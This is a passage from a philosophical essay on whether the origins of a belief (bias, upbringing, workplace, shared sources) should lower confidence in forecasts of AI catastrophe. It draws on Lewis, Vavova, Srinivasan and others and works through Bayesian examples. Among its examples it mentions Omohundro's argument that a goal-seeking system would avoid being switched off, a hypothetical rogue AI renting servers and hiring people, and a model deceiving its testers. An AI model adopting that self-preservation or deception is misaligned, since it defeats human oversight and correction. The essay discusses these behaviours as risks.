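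Kekulé's reverie about the snake belongs to the context of discovery. The justification came from chemists who tested the idea. If benzene's six carbon atoms form a symmetrical ring, replacing one hydrogen atom with chlorine should give only one compound, and replacing two should give exactly three. Chemists found exactly that. In 1929 the crystallographer Kathleen Lonsdale confirmed the ring by X-raying a close relative of benzene. By then nobody had any reason to care how Kekulé thought of it. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky writes that it would make no difference if Kekulé had taken the hypothesis from a randomly generated picture or a fraudulent spiritualist.

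Although Yudkowsky gives arguments priority over origins, he thinks people need to consider where ideas came from when the evidence is less clear-cut. In those cases, he says, they should trust experts more than laypeople if the field has earned it, and distrust anyone with suspect motives who can't offer an argument independent of their own authority.

This condition matters a lot for AI, because nobody has evidence about extinction comparable to Lonsdale's. People estimate the probability of extinction mostly by judgment, drawing on experiments on present models, some abstract reasoning about goals, and a few historical analogies. A chemist who had to bet on the benzene ring in 1865, before most of the tests, would have had good reason to ask how Kekulé arrived at it.

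### Dworkin and lucky beliefs

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin offered a bolder defense in 1996. He described a well-paid person who believes that justice requires higher taxes to help the poor, and who takes some pride in holding a view that costs her money. She is then persuaded that people form moral opinions only out of self-interest, often unconsciously. Dworkin thought this theory silly, but he argued that accepting it would still give her no reason to change her mind about taxes. Her opinion was about justice, and she had never offered her own unselfishness as an argument for it. She could count it as luck that her interests had led her to the truth.

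A pessimist about AI could reason in the same way. Suppose she became a pessimist because her roommate left a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on the kitchen table, and that with a different roommate she would now be an optimist. She doesn't cite the roommate as evidence for her view. If Bostrom's arguments are good, finding them by accident doesn't make them any worse, and she was lucky to come across them.

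However, Dworkin was defending moral convictions, partly on the grounds that morality, unlike astrology, makes no causal claims for science to contradict. A forecast that machines will kill people is a causal claim, so how someone arrived at it may matter, just as it matters whether a barometer responds to air pressure. An optimist with a different roommate could also call himself lucky. At least one of the two is wrong, and neither can find out which by consulting the belief in question. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies to Dworkin that evidence of one's own error is still evidence.

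### What writers on AI risk make of it

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a 2008 book chapter that describes the main experimental findings on bias. A section headed "A final caution" tells readers not to enjoy those findings too much, because any true idea that makes people uncomfortable will resemble at least one known psychological error. He gives the example of a novel about an asteroid that destroys civilization. A critic might call the book apocalyptic and see in it the author's inability to cope with a complex society. That could be sound literary criticism, but estimating how often asteroids hit the Earth requires studying astronomy and the historical record. Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about the writer Joel Garreau, who seemed to think it more mature to expect machine intelligence to rise slowly than quickly,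 when how steeply it will rise is a technical question.

Just before this caution, Yudkowsky lists psychological reasons why people might ignore threats to humanity's survival. They may have seen too many films in which somebody saves the world, or they may search harder for arguments that humanity will survive than for arguments that it won't. He is answering people who ask why, if a danger is real, so few others are doing anything about it. Those people treat others' calm as evidence of safety, so it is fair to ask what produces the calm, even though the question resembles Bulverism. An experiment he describes, by Bibb Latané and John Darley, suggests that calm in a group is weak evidence of safety. Smoke seeped into a room from under a door, and 75% of people who were alone reported it. When three people were together, somebody reported it only 38% of the time. A person sitting with two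 others who had been told to ignore the smoke reported it only 10% of the time.

The same reasoning allows an optimist to ask what produces the alarm at Anthropic, whenever a pessimist cites that alarm as evidence.

*Cognitive biases* also usefully distinguishes charges of bias that return the discussion to the facts from charges that don't. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a detailed story more probable than a less detailed version of it. A critic who accuses a pessimist of this has to list the details he thinks make her story unlikely, such as a rogue system renting servers, earning money and hiring people to run errands. The pessimist can then defend each detail or drop it. A critic who says the pessimist only wants to feel important gives her no such details to answer.

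Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who later wrote a detailed scenario of AI's near future with Kokotajlo and others, doubts that most accusations of bias are worth making. He makes a general argument, not one specific to AI, in Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019). An accuser could call him a likely conservative, because he is a well-off straight white man, or a likely liberal, because he is an atheist Jewish psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. Accusers can also invent a bias by renaming the opinion. Someone who says that people want to regulate technology companies because of "anti-tech populism" may only be restating that people want to regulate them. In arguments about AI, "doomerism" is similarly used to explain why people expect doom.

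Alexander also finds it hard to say which way a bias should count. The person most affected by a question has the strongest motive to reach a particular answer, but often knows the most about it. In one of his examples, King Edward and a Jew debate whether to expel the Jews from England. The Jew has more at stake, and it would be perverse to discount his opinion for that reason. An engineer at an AI laboratory similarly has a stake in the answer and has spent years watching the models. Without a principle for deciding which of these should count more, people can treat her as an expert or as biased depending on whether they agree with her.

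He does allow people to mention a bias when the listener doesn't already know about it, when somebody has measured it, or when a less biased source is available. The research on drug trials meets all three conditions. The remark that AI executives own shares fails the first, because everyone knows it, and mostly fails the second. Whether it meets the third depends on the question. Readers who distrust a company's tests of its own model can look for tests by outsiders, but everyone who forecasts whether humanity will survive has a stake in the outcome.

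Alexander is much keener on people looking for their own biases. He suspects he dislikes communism partly because many of the communists he met were nasty to him, so he reads communist books in search of good arguments. An optimist with shares in OpenAI could read Omohundro's papers for the same reason, which would lead him back to judging the arguments themselves.

Byrd's *The Bias Fallacy* reduces the position to the logical point that "they're biased" doesn't entail "they're wrong". That is true, but a debunker who argues from probabilities doesn't need the entailment. A reader objected on these grounds under the post, saying that a source with a bad record is more likely than not to be wrong again. Byrd agreed that this could be a careful inductive argument and only doubted that most people who complain of bias have it in mind.

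### Every belief has causes

Lewis accused Bulverists of a double standard. He said they try to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons" while they themselves have reasons and not causes (quoted in a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up*, 2017). He wrote that all beliefs have causes and that a reason is a special kind of cause.

The sociologist Karl Mannheim observed in *Ideology and Utopia* (1929) that Marxists traced their opponents' ideas to class interests, and that others soon used the same method on the Marxists. He quoted Max Weber's remark that the materialist view of history isn't a cab that people can get in and out of as they like. Mannheim concluded that scholars should look for the social roots of every outlook, including their own, but he didn't think that finding them proved an outlook false.

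If having a cause were enough to discredit a belief, a debunker could debunk anything, including his own theory. Srinivasan (2015) observes in *The Archimedean Urge* that she believes Paris is the capital of France only because somebody taught her so. People who grew up among flat-earthers would probably think the Earth was flat, but this gives nobody else a reason to doubt that it is round, as Egeland (2022) says in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*. A debunker therefore needs a principle for telling which causes discredit a belief.

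Srinivasan argues that the principle a debunker relies on is vulnerable to his own argument. One candidate principle says that a person doesn't know something if she would have believed it even had it been false. This is controversial because it implies that nobody knows they aren't a brain in a vat, since a brain with the right stimulation would also believe that it had a body. The appeal of such arguments seems to vary with culture. Srinivasan cites a 2003 study in which Westerners accepted them more readily than South Asians did. Her 2019 paper mentions another candidate, that knowledge can't come from a method that might easily have led to a false belief, and she notes that philosophers who trained recently at Oxford are especially likely to accept it. If an upbringing discredits the philosophical opinions it produces, it also discredits these principles, so by his own standards a debunker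 isn't entitled to rely on them.

She grants that the conclusion of a self-defeating argument may still be true, even though the argument gives nobody a reason to accept it.

Her objection is aimed at a sweeping doubt about philosophy, and it works equally well against a critic who says that everyone's opinion about AI merely reflects their surroundings. It works badly against narrower charges. Someone who says that one thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees needn't distrust all thermometers, provided they can point to a fault the others lack. Similarly, a critic who owns no AI shares can claim that owning them distorts people's judgment, because the critic's own belief has other causes. This critic does need the principle that a reading which doesn't depend on the temperature is a poor guide to it, but people of every philosophical school already rely on that principle.

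Another of Srinivasan's arguments is harder to answer. She imagines a critic who says that she is a feminist only because of her education, and that believing whatever one learned at school is an unreliable method. She would reply that she reached her views by reflecting on women's experiences, including her own, with the help of feminist theory. She thinks there is no neutral way to choose between these descriptions of her method, because the choice depends on whether feminism is right. Hamiel and a safety researcher at Anthropic could have the same quarrel. He would say that she absorbed her views from the office, and she would say that she studied how models behave. Whose description is more accurate depends on whether her experiments are good evidence, so they would have to examine the experiments, as Lewis would have told them to do at the start.

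They might not have to go quite that far. If she had written down an estimate before she joined and revised it whenever an experiment surprised her, that would support her account. If her estimate had risen steadily toward the office average, whatever the experiments found, that would support his. Someone with no opinion about how dangerous AI is could learn something from either record.

### When both sides look compromised

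Financial interest can explain both alarm and reassurance about AI. So can temperament, since a taste for apocalypse can lead to alarm and a faith in progress to reassurance. Whether these charges of bias cancel out, leaving only the arguments to judge, depends on what the reader was relying on.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and then hears from two experts, one alarmed and one reassuring. The alarmed expert's testimony has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of danger, and the reassuring expert's has a ratio of 3 against it, so the reader stays at 5%. If the reader then learns that each expert would have said the same thing whatever the facts, both ratios become 1 and the estimate is still 5%, so the two charges of bias cancel. If the reader had discovered only the alarmed expert's bias, the estimate would have fallen to about 1.7%, which is why debunking only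 one side is misleading.

Now suppose that three experts are alarmed and one is reassuring, and that their opinions are independent and carry equal weight. Together they multiply the odds of catastrophe by 9, which takes the reader from 5% to about 32%. If all four are unreliable in the same way, the reader has to go back to 5%. The accusations apply equally to both sides, but they still remove most of the reader's confidence. Similarly, a jury that learns that witnesses on both sides took bribes can't restore its trust in one witness by pointing to the other's bribe.

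Biases can offset one another in the same person, as a conservative background and liberal colleagues might in Alexander's case. Averaging optimists' and pessimists' estimates can also offset their biases, but only if the biases are about equally strong. Nobody knows whether owning OpenAI shares lowers people's estimates of the risk as much as having fearful friends raises them.

A better argument for ignoring such charges is that they are easy to make. If a clever critic can find a discreditable motive for any belief about AI, true or false, then finding one is no evidence against the belief. This is a reason to ignore many accusations, but not those supported by measurements, as the drug-trial findings are.

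### Checked arguments and hypnosis

The case for setting origins aside is strongest for someone who has examined an argument and found no flaw in it. Omohundro's argument about self-protection is short enough to check. A system can seldom achieve a goal after it has been switched off, so a system that plans well has a reason to avoid being switched off, almost whatever its goal is. A reader who has followed these steps isn't taking Omohundro's word for them, so they would be no weaker if she learned that he had made the argument up to impress people. And if she thinks that real AI systems don't pursue goals in that way, his sincerity gives her no reason to change her mind.

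An argument can have a flaw that its readers have missed. In 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and it was accepted for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a mistake. Readers who want a conclusion to be true may check the steps less carefully, so the causes of a belief can matter even to people who have checked the argument themselves. Those causes matter less when the argument is short and people who hoped to refute it have also checked it.

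The position looks weakest when a belief has no argument behind it. Vavova imagines discovering that someone hypnotized her into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine (the capital is Augusta). She says the discovery should make her doubt the belief, just as looking it up in an atlas would. On her reading, Dworkin's view implies that she may ignore the hypnosis, and she notes that Dworkin accepted consequences like this.

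A follower of Lewis could reply that the rule already covers this case. The hypnotized believer should look for her reasons, find that she has none, and drop the belief. But most people who hold the correct belief about Augusta couldn't give a reason either, because they have forgotten where they learned it. The hypnotized belief and an ordinary memory may feel identical to her, and the only difference she could discover is how she acquired each.

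A cleverer hypnotist could make a bad argument look convincing. His subject would go through it step by step, as Lewis advised, and sincerely report that it was sound. If the subject could write the argument down, a friend who had never met the hypnotist could check it for him. An engineer whose 10% estimate rests on years of watching models behave can write down the number and some of the incidents, but she can't give a friend the experience that made her weigh them as she did.

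## The case that origins can lower confidence, and by how much

Nearly everyone has made some casual choice that later shaped their opinions. In 1961 the political philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences, while those trained at Harvard tended to reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives "Ophthalmologists are doctors" as an example of an analytic sentence, which is true because of what its words mean, and "Ophthalmologists are rich" as an example of a synthetic one, whose truth also depends on facts about the world. Both groups of philosophers knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction,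 and realized that in some sense he did so because he had gone to Oxford. He found this disturbing, since going to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

An AI researcher could make the same discovery about herself. Suppose she had job offers from Anthropic and from a company where hardly anyone worries about extinction. She thought the two companies were equally good places to learn about AI and picked Anthropic because it was closer to her sister's house. Five years later she puts the chance of extinction at 10%. She then learns that recruits at both companies nearly always end up agreeing with their colleagues.

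Debunkers need a principle that separates harmful influences on belief, such as hypnosis, from harmless ones, and Vavova uses Cohen's story to look for it. She calls an influence irrelevant if it shaped a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Nearly every belief has been shaped by at least one irrelevant influence.

Some causes of a belief don't count against it because, as Lewis said, they are also reasons for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both explains and justifies his belief. Likewise, a researcher who is worried about AI because she watched a model deceive its testers has a reason for her worry. If her sister is worried because of where she lives, that cause is harder to defend as a reason.

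### A 50 percent chance of manipulation

Vavova's main example is an imaginary experiment. A volunteer watches a short video and then reads some data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. She knows nothing about the subject, but she finds the data so overwhelming that she buys a puppy for her grandmother, who hates animals. The experimenters then email her to say that half of the volunteers saw a video with subliminal cues that primed them to interpret the data in a particular way, and that all of those volunteers found the data compelling. They can't tell her which group she was in.

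The volunteer can't settle the matter by reasoning that pet therapy works, that she believes it works, and that she must therefore have been lucky enough to see the harmless video. A volunteer who had seen the other video could reason the same way. But an experimenter who has also read the data can fairly say that luckily nobody primed her. Somebody might have, but she has no evidence of it, whereas the volunteer knows there is a 50% chance that she herself was primed.

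Vavova concludes that an influence should worry people when it makes error probable, not just possible. She illustrates the difference with two conversations over coffee. In one, a friend says that they might both be brains in vats, receiving signals that imitate a café. In the other, the friend admits that they tossed a coin the day before to decide whether to put the listener's brain in a vat. Only the second conversation gives the listener a new reason to doubt that the coffee is real.

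### What counts as an independent reason

Under Vavova's Good Independent Reason Principle, someone who has good independent reason to believe that she is mistaken about something must adjust her confidence accordingly, as far as she can. "Mistaken" here covers being irrational, unreliable or overconfident as well as being wrong. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the evidence and arguments for it. The size and direction of the adjustment depend on what the person knows about what influenced her belief. Someone who knows that her friends exaggerate dangers can lower her estimate, but someone who knows only that her judgment is poor may be unable to tell whether to raise or lower it.

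To apply the principle, the researcher at Anthropic has to set aside her 10% estimate and the experiments that led her to it. She still knows that she considered the two companies equally good, that their recruits come to different conclusions, and that at least one group must be wrong. That gives her a reason to think the mistake could be hers. Arguing that the other company must be a worse place to learn about AI because its staff can't see the danger would rely on her own view of the danger, which the discovery called into question. Cohen is in the same position, and Vavova thinks he should become less confident about the analytic/synthetic distinction.

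Cohen's position would be stronger if he had another reason to trust Oxford. Vavova imagines that Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. Quine, was extremely charismatic and that Oxford's, A. J. Ayer, was a bore. Harvard students would then have been more likely to adopt their teacher's opinions uncritically, and Cohen would have been lucky to go to Oxford. The AI researcher could similarly point out that her company gives recruits a year to run their own experiments, while the other company fires people who disagree with the boss. She can use these facts because they are about how the companies work, not about what AI will do.

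The principle does not count against most beliefs because it applies only when there is a reason to suspect error. In *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief*, Schechter describes feeling hungry, opening the fridge and noticing that the light bulb has burned out. His hunger helped cause his belief about the bulb and has nothing to do with whether the bulb works, but there is no reason to think that hunger makes people misjudge light bulbs.

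White was considering a more demanding principle, which says that people must become less confident unless they have an independent reason to think they are right. He objected that this leads to a very general skepticism. For instance, nobody could go on trusting their senses, because any evidence that the senses are reliable comes through the senses. He inferred that people must sometimes be entitled to trust their own reasoning without independent support. Vavova agrees that the demanding principle is hopeless but thinks her own avoids the problem, because it requires people to revise their confidence only when they have evidence that they are unreliable.

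An awkward consequence of Vavova's principle is that it requires less doubt about a belief the more that belief has shaped the rest of a person's thinking. She imagines that every other belief Cohen holds depends on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he set the distinction aside, he would have nothing left with which to judge his own reliability, so the principle wouldn't require him to change his mind. Vavova accepts this, because evidence means something only against a background of other beliefs. But milder versions of the problem are common. A pessimist or optimist who has come to judge newspapers, colleagues and whole professions by their views on AI will find few independent reasons to doubt herself.

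Some philosophers also reject the ban on using the disputed belief. Korman and Locke, in *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, imagine a woman who believes that God created everything and then learns that her belief is a by-product of evolution. She reassures herself that God created evolution too. Korman and Locke see nothing wrong with this. They argue that forbidding her to rely on her belief assumes that the discovery has already defeated it, which is what the debunker was supposed to show. On their view, Vavova's volunteer would still have to worry, because even if pet therapy works, there is a 50% chance that her belief came from the video. The AI researcher, however, could perhaps say that AI is dangerous, that people who work with it every day would notice, and that her office is a reliable guide. An engineer at the other company could use the same reasoning to conclude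 that AI is safe. Each would feel reassured, though at least one of them is wrong. Vavova's stricter rule seems better suited to such a dispute.

Another objection is that both offices may be reasonable. According to permissivists, the same evidence can justify more than one conclusion. They say jurors can disagree about a difficult case, or scientists about what killed the dinosaurs, without anyone being irrational. Vavova replies that people can still fall short of their own standards. If the researcher prides herself on basing her beliefs on the experiments and discovers that she has been adopting her lunch companions' views, she has made an error even if permissivism is true.

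### Reasons to check

Many influences on a belief are worrying but not bad enough to justify a change of mind. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these gray cases. His main example is Silvia, a historian of medicine who describes herself as apolitical but whose parent was a prominent communist. Her research group finds confidential documents showing that the Soviets contained an outbreak of plague in the late 1930s. A friend who hasn't read the documents tells her not to trust her judgment of them, because her upbringing may have made her unconsciously sympathetic to communists. Yarandi thinks the worry is legitimate but doubts that it is enough to make Silvia give up her conclusion.

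He argues that in such cases the influence gives people a reason to do something, such as recheck the evidence or look for more. In another of his examples, Jane has concluded from library documents that Catherine the Great sang Homer's poems in the bath. She then hears that somebody has planted forgeries in one of the city's more than 800 libraries. The chance that it was the library she used is about one in 800, which is far too low to make her abandon her finding but high enough to justify a phone call. When the receptionist tells her that forgers had replaced more than 90% of the library's historical documents before she started her research, she should abandon the finding.

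Yarandi thinks people in gray cases have a good reason to check, though not a duty. Checking is a sensible response to many of the accusations in the AI dispute. If a critic tells an employee at Anthropic that she may have absorbed her fears from colleagues, and neither of them knows how strong the effect is, she could ask a skeptic outside the company to read the experiments she finds most alarming. She need not lower her estimate of the risk before she gets the answer.

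### Whether the problem is only disagreement

White suspects that the origins of a belief are not in themselves a reason to doubt it. He thinks Cohen should be troubled that intelligent philosophers at Harvard disagree with him, and that the story about graduate school merely draws Cohen's attention to the disagreement. If White is right, a pessimist who already knows that Yann LeCun disagrees with her gains no further reason to doubt her opinion by hearing where it came from.

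White considers an obvious test of this view. Suppose Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to believe that if it had any, they would reject the distinction. White grants that Cohen should still be worried, even though nobody actually disagrees with him. But White thinks the worry makes sense only because capable students would have disagreed after hearing the best case for the other side, which he says is just the problem of disagreement again.

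Vavova answers that imaginary disagreement is too easy to find. Somebody could disagree with any belief, so White needs to explain why these imaginary students matter when most imaginary critics don't. Even if every irrelevant influence came with some disagreement, that correlation wouldn't show that the disagreement made the influence worrying. Disagreement and irrelevant influence also tend to be signs of different errors. When two people add up the same column of figures and get different totals, one of them has probably just made a careless mistake, whereas indoctrination and bias cause systematic errors that are likely to recur.

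She also gives cases that don't depend on anyone disagreeing. If a dictator has brainwashed everyone, the lack of dissent shouldn't reassure anyone. If natural selection shaped human moral beliefs without regard to their truth, people have a reason to doubt those beliefs. They have that reason even if evolution, had it gone differently, would have produced nothing more complex than slugs, which have no moral beliefs and so couldn't disagree with ours.

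The same could be true of AI. Suppose every AI researcher feared extinction, and all of them had grown up reading the same few novels about rebellious machines. Their agreement wouldn't settle whether the novels had misled them. White could say that people who had never read the novels might disagree. But those people's views would matter only because we already had reason to think the novels distort judgment.

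Schechter also argues that origins can undermine states of mind other than beliefs. A man who learns that his desire to dance like a chicken came from a hypnotist at a party has a reason to stop taking it seriously. Other people may find his desire strange, but they don't disagree with it as they might with a belief. Schechter suggests that disagreement and suspicious origins are two forms of the same problem, because both can leave a person without a good explanation of how she, in particular, managed to get things right.

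### A test for when support fails

Vavova's principle doesn't give a way to calculate how far confidence should fall. That calculation requires an account of when a source supports a belief and when that support fails.

Korman and Locke ask whether an explanation is missing. In their example, Nysha reads in a book that there are monarch butterflies in Namibia. She then learns that the author has never been to Namibia or read or heard anything about it, and made everything up. They say she should give up her belief because she can no longer suppose that the facts about Namibia are appropriately connected to it.

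It is hard to say which connection between a belief and a fact is appropriate. If the fact itself had to help cause the belief, every forecast would be ruled out, since a catastrophe in 2035 can't have caused anybody's alarm in 2026. Korman and Locke therefore require only that the facts behind a belief support it, as past sunrises support the expectation of another. The behavior of present AI systems could support a forecast about future ones in the same way.

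Bourget and Mendelovici (2023), in *Debunking Debunking*, propose a simpler test that doesn't mention explanation. A person's support for a belief is debunked when she learns that this support is no more likely to exist if the belief is true than if it is false. In one of their examples, Carlos believes that Bob is a good student because Bob got an A in Alice's class, but then learns that Alice gives everyone an A. Good and bad students were equally certain to get an A from her, so the grade is no evidence of Bob's ability.

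In symbols, evidence *J* supports a belief *P* only if p(*J*|*P*) is greater than p(*J*|not-*P*), where p(*J*|*P*) is the probability of *J* if *P* is true. *J* therefore doesn't support *P* when the likelihood ratio, p(*J*|*P*)/p(*J*|not-*P*), is one or less. A ratio of exactly one corresponds to the off-track process in Kahane's schema. Bourget and Mendelovici point out that this condition is equivalent to the ordinary definition of evidence as something that makes a belief more probable. If they are right, debunking arguments need no special principle about psychology or history. An account of a belief's origin matters only if it changes how well someone thinks the evidence supports the belief.

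The test applies to one source of support at a time. Bourget and Mendelovici imagine that a random cosmic event gives a child, Gabby, the fixed belief that ripe Gala apples are red before she has heard of them. As an adult she sees many red Gala apples, though nothing she sees can strengthen or weaken the belief. When she learns about the cosmic event, she should stop treating her conviction as evidence. But she has still seen the apples, and seeing them justifies the belief even though it didn't cause it. Bourget and Mendelovici think this case refutes theories like Korman and Locke's that are based only on what explains a belief. In practice the two sides are closer, since Korman and Locke also say that someone who has other good grounds may keep her belief. Similarly, a woman whose parents brought her up to dread robots, and who later checks Omohundro's argument and finds no flaw in it,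 can stop treating her dread as evidence and still rely on the argument.

Evidence can also fail to support a conclusion when each step in the reasoning looks sound. Suppose most of a laboratory's staff say in a survey that they are worried about safety. That is some evidence that the laboratory takes safety seriously, and taking safety seriously is some evidence that its next model will be safe. But the staff may be worried because of what they have seen of the next model. Bourget and Mendelovici give a similar example about a student's grades and conclude that a debunker can challenge a whole chain of reasoning without finding a faulty step. Anyone who treats the survey as a reason for optimism has to ask how likely its result would be if the next model were dangerous.

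### How far an estimate should move

Suppose a reader gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance for reasons of her own, and then hears a researcher warn that one is coming. She thinks he had an 80% chance of giving this warning if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 20%, or 4, so the warning multiplies her odds of catastrophe by 4. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, which become 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

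The table gives the result for this warning and for several others. The reader starts from 10% each time.

| Who gives the warning | Probability of the warning if the danger is real | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher with no known bias | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% |
| One researcher with some bias toward alarm | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 15% |
| One researcher who would be as likely to warn either way | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 10% |
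| One researcher who loses money by warning | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 47% |
| Three researchers who judged independently | 0.512 | 0.008 | 64 | 88% |
| Three researchers who rely on a single source | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% |

A bias toward alarm weakens a warning as evidence by making false warnings more common. Even if the bias is strong enough to make the warning worthless as evidence, the reader only returns to the 10% she started with. The warning itself could lower her confidence below 10% only if the researcher were more likely to give it when there was no danger than when there was.

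The reader will seldom know for certain that someone is biased. She is more likely to be in the position of Vavova's volunteer. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the researcher is unbiased and would give a false warning with probability 0.2, and a 50% chance that he is biased and would warn with probability 0.8 whether or not the danger is real. The overall probability of a false warning is then 0.5, so her estimate should be about 15%.

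This estimate is below the midpoint between 31% and 10%, about 20%, because the warning is itself evidence that the researcher is biased. People who would warn whatever the facts give more warnings than people who wouldn't, so his warning raises the chance that he is biased from 50% to about 75%. Even an unproven suspicion of bias can therefore lower the estimate considerably, provided there are real grounds for thinking bias as likely as not. If the grounds are weak, so that the chance of bias is only 5% before he warns, the estimate falls from 31% to about 28%.

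All these probabilities are invented, and readers may have little idea what to put in the table instead. Medicine gives a rough sense of scale. In the Cochrane review of drug trials, studies with a company sponsor found the product effective 1.27 times as often as other studies did. Suppose that half of all drugs work, and that an unsponsored study finds a drug effective with probability 0.8 if it works and 0.2 if it doesn't. If all the extra favorable results are false, sponsorship raises the 0.2 to about 0.47, which is close to the second row of the table. So a bias of roughly the size that researchers have measured in medicine could remove most, but not all, of a warning's force. Nobody knows whether a bias toward alarm at an AI company is larger or smaller than this, and the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne doubts that people can reliably judge bias in their opponents.

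A warning that costs the speaker money can raise the estimate further than one from a researcher with no known bias. In the table, this is because the cost deters a larger share of false warnings than of true ones. If it halved both, from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.1, warnings would be rarer but the ratio would still be 4. The difference in deterrence is plausible, because someone with only a vague suspicion is less likely to give up his shares than someone who has seen convincing evidence. But it may not hold for a fanatic, or for someone who expects fame to make up for the money.

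How much weight agreement among several people deserves depends on where they got their opinions. If three researchers each studied the question separately, the probability that all three would give false warnings is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008, which is why the reader's estimate rises to 88%. If all three are repeating what they read in the same internal report, they will be right or wrong together, and their three warnings are worth no more than one, even if none of them is dishonest or biased. Showing only that they share a source therefore lowers the estimate to 31%, as much as proving two of the three warnings worthless would.

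Even a 50% chance that the three rely on a single source should lower the reader's estimate to about 41%, much nearer to 31% than to 88%. If all three are wrong, one mistake in a shared source is usually a likelier explanation than three separate mistakes. An outsider who has heard warnings from dozens of people at Anthropic may learn more by finding out how many of them looked at different evidence than by asking whether any of them has a motive.

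### Where values come in

People also explain each other's views on AI by their values. A critic might say that a pessimist is worried because she cares so much about future generations, or that an optimist is calm because he cares so much about economic growth. Values can affect a forecast in at least three ways: by determining which question a person studies, how much evidence she demands, or what answer she gives. The strength of the criticism depends heavily on which of these the critic means.

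Caring about humanity's distant future may lead a person to study extinction rather than wages, but that doesn't by itself make her conclusions less reliable. Yarandi imagines promising a child an expensive toy if he learns how litmus paper works. The child finds out that vinegar turns it red. He looked because he wanted the toy, but if vinegar had turned the paper blue, he would have learned that instead. His motive doesn't change either probability in the likelihood ratio, so it gives no reason to trust his finding less.

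A narrow choice of question can still mislead people. A researcher who spends her time trying to make models misbehave will probably find some alarming examples whether or not the models are dangerous. Ten examples from 20 attempts are much stronger evidence of danger than ten from a million, so she and her readers should ask how many she would have found if the models were safe. This problem comes from how she chose her sample, and it would be the same if her motive were to win a prize.

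Values can legitimately affect how much evidence people demand before they act. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure scientists need to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. They should want more evidence that a drug isn't poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Someone who thinks extinction would be incomparably bad might call for a slowdown at a 5% risk, while someone who worries more about the cures a slowdown would delay might wait for 50%, even if the two agree exactly on the probability. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it. A researcher's estimate of 10% need not depend on how much she minds extinction.

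If the researcher says only that AI is dangerous, the audience has to allow for how readily she gives warnings. Suppose she speaks up at the slightest sign of trouble, and so gives a warning with probability 0.95 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it isn't. The ratio is about 1.6, so a reader who started at 10% should move to about 15%, not to 31%. This smaller update is right even if she has no bias and her own estimate is sound.

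Demanding more evidence for one conclusion than for another is different when someone is forming an opinion rather than deciding whether to act on it. A pessimist might accept an alarming experiment after one reading but check a reassuring one three times for mistakes. An optimist might do the opposite. Each will find more mistakes in the results they dislike, and their estimates will drift apart even if the experiments are equally good. This should lower confidence in their conclusions to the extent that their standards were uneven. They can easily correct for it by checking the experiments they like just as carefully.

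A belief about AI risk loses the most credibility when the believer's values alone determine it. An optimist might reject the danger because admitting it would give the government power over his industry, and a pessimist might accept it because she despises the people who run that industry. Each would hold the same view whatever AI was like, so the likelihood ratio is one and their conviction is not evidence for or against the danger. Similarly, the philosopher Heather Douglas allows values to guide what scientists study and how much evidence they require, but not to take the place of evidence.

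A critic who says only that someone's values influenced her view has not yet given a reason to discount it. He also has to show that she would have reached the same conclusion if the evidence had pointed the other way, or at least that she would have been slow to notice that it did. Her record may provide evidence of this, for example if a model behaved better than she had predicted and she became more worried.

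People can also doubt their values because of where those values came from. Suppose a student learns that she cares about the trillions of people who may live in the distant future only because the college society that recruited her had a charming president. Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume would say that this discovery couldn't undermine her concern if it is a basic desire, because basic desires can't be irrational. Schechter is inclined to disagree, and offers the counterexample of someone who wants, for its own sake, to build and maintain the fourth-largest ball of twine on the East Coast. If he is right, the student may have reason to care less about the distant future. She would then do less about a 10% chance of extinction, but she would have no new reason to doubt that estimate.

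Fear is more closely connected to the facts than other feelings about AI. Schechter suggests that a fear is fitting only if there is a real danger, and that its strength should match how likely and how bad the outcome is. Suppose a woman who treats her dread of AI as a sign of danger learns that it comes from a film she saw when she was nine. She should stop treating it that way, because the film would have frightened her just as much if AI were harmless. She should also drop any part of her risk estimate that depended on the dread. If the rest comes from experiments, she can keep it, along with as much fear as it justifies.

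## Whether confidence rests on argument, trust or judgment

Few people could say how much of their estimate of AI risk comes from experiments, how much from their friends and how much from a film. This matters because Lewis's followers and the debunkers tend to have different people in mind. Lewis imagined someone who had worked through a sum. A reader who raised their estimate from 2% to 10% because of Hubinger's statement had taken another person's word. Vavova's volunteer read the data herself but had to judge how strong it was.

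A person's confidence in a forecast can come from an argument they have checked, from trust in someone else, or from their own judgment of how much weight the premises deserve. Most people rely on all three, and facts about a belief's origins affect each one differently.

### One short argument

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes an argument short enough to use as a test case. Lightly reworded, it goes:

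1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own.
2. People won't work out how to give those systems goals that are compatible with human welfare.
3. The systems will be highly competent, and so will gain the power to achieve their goals.
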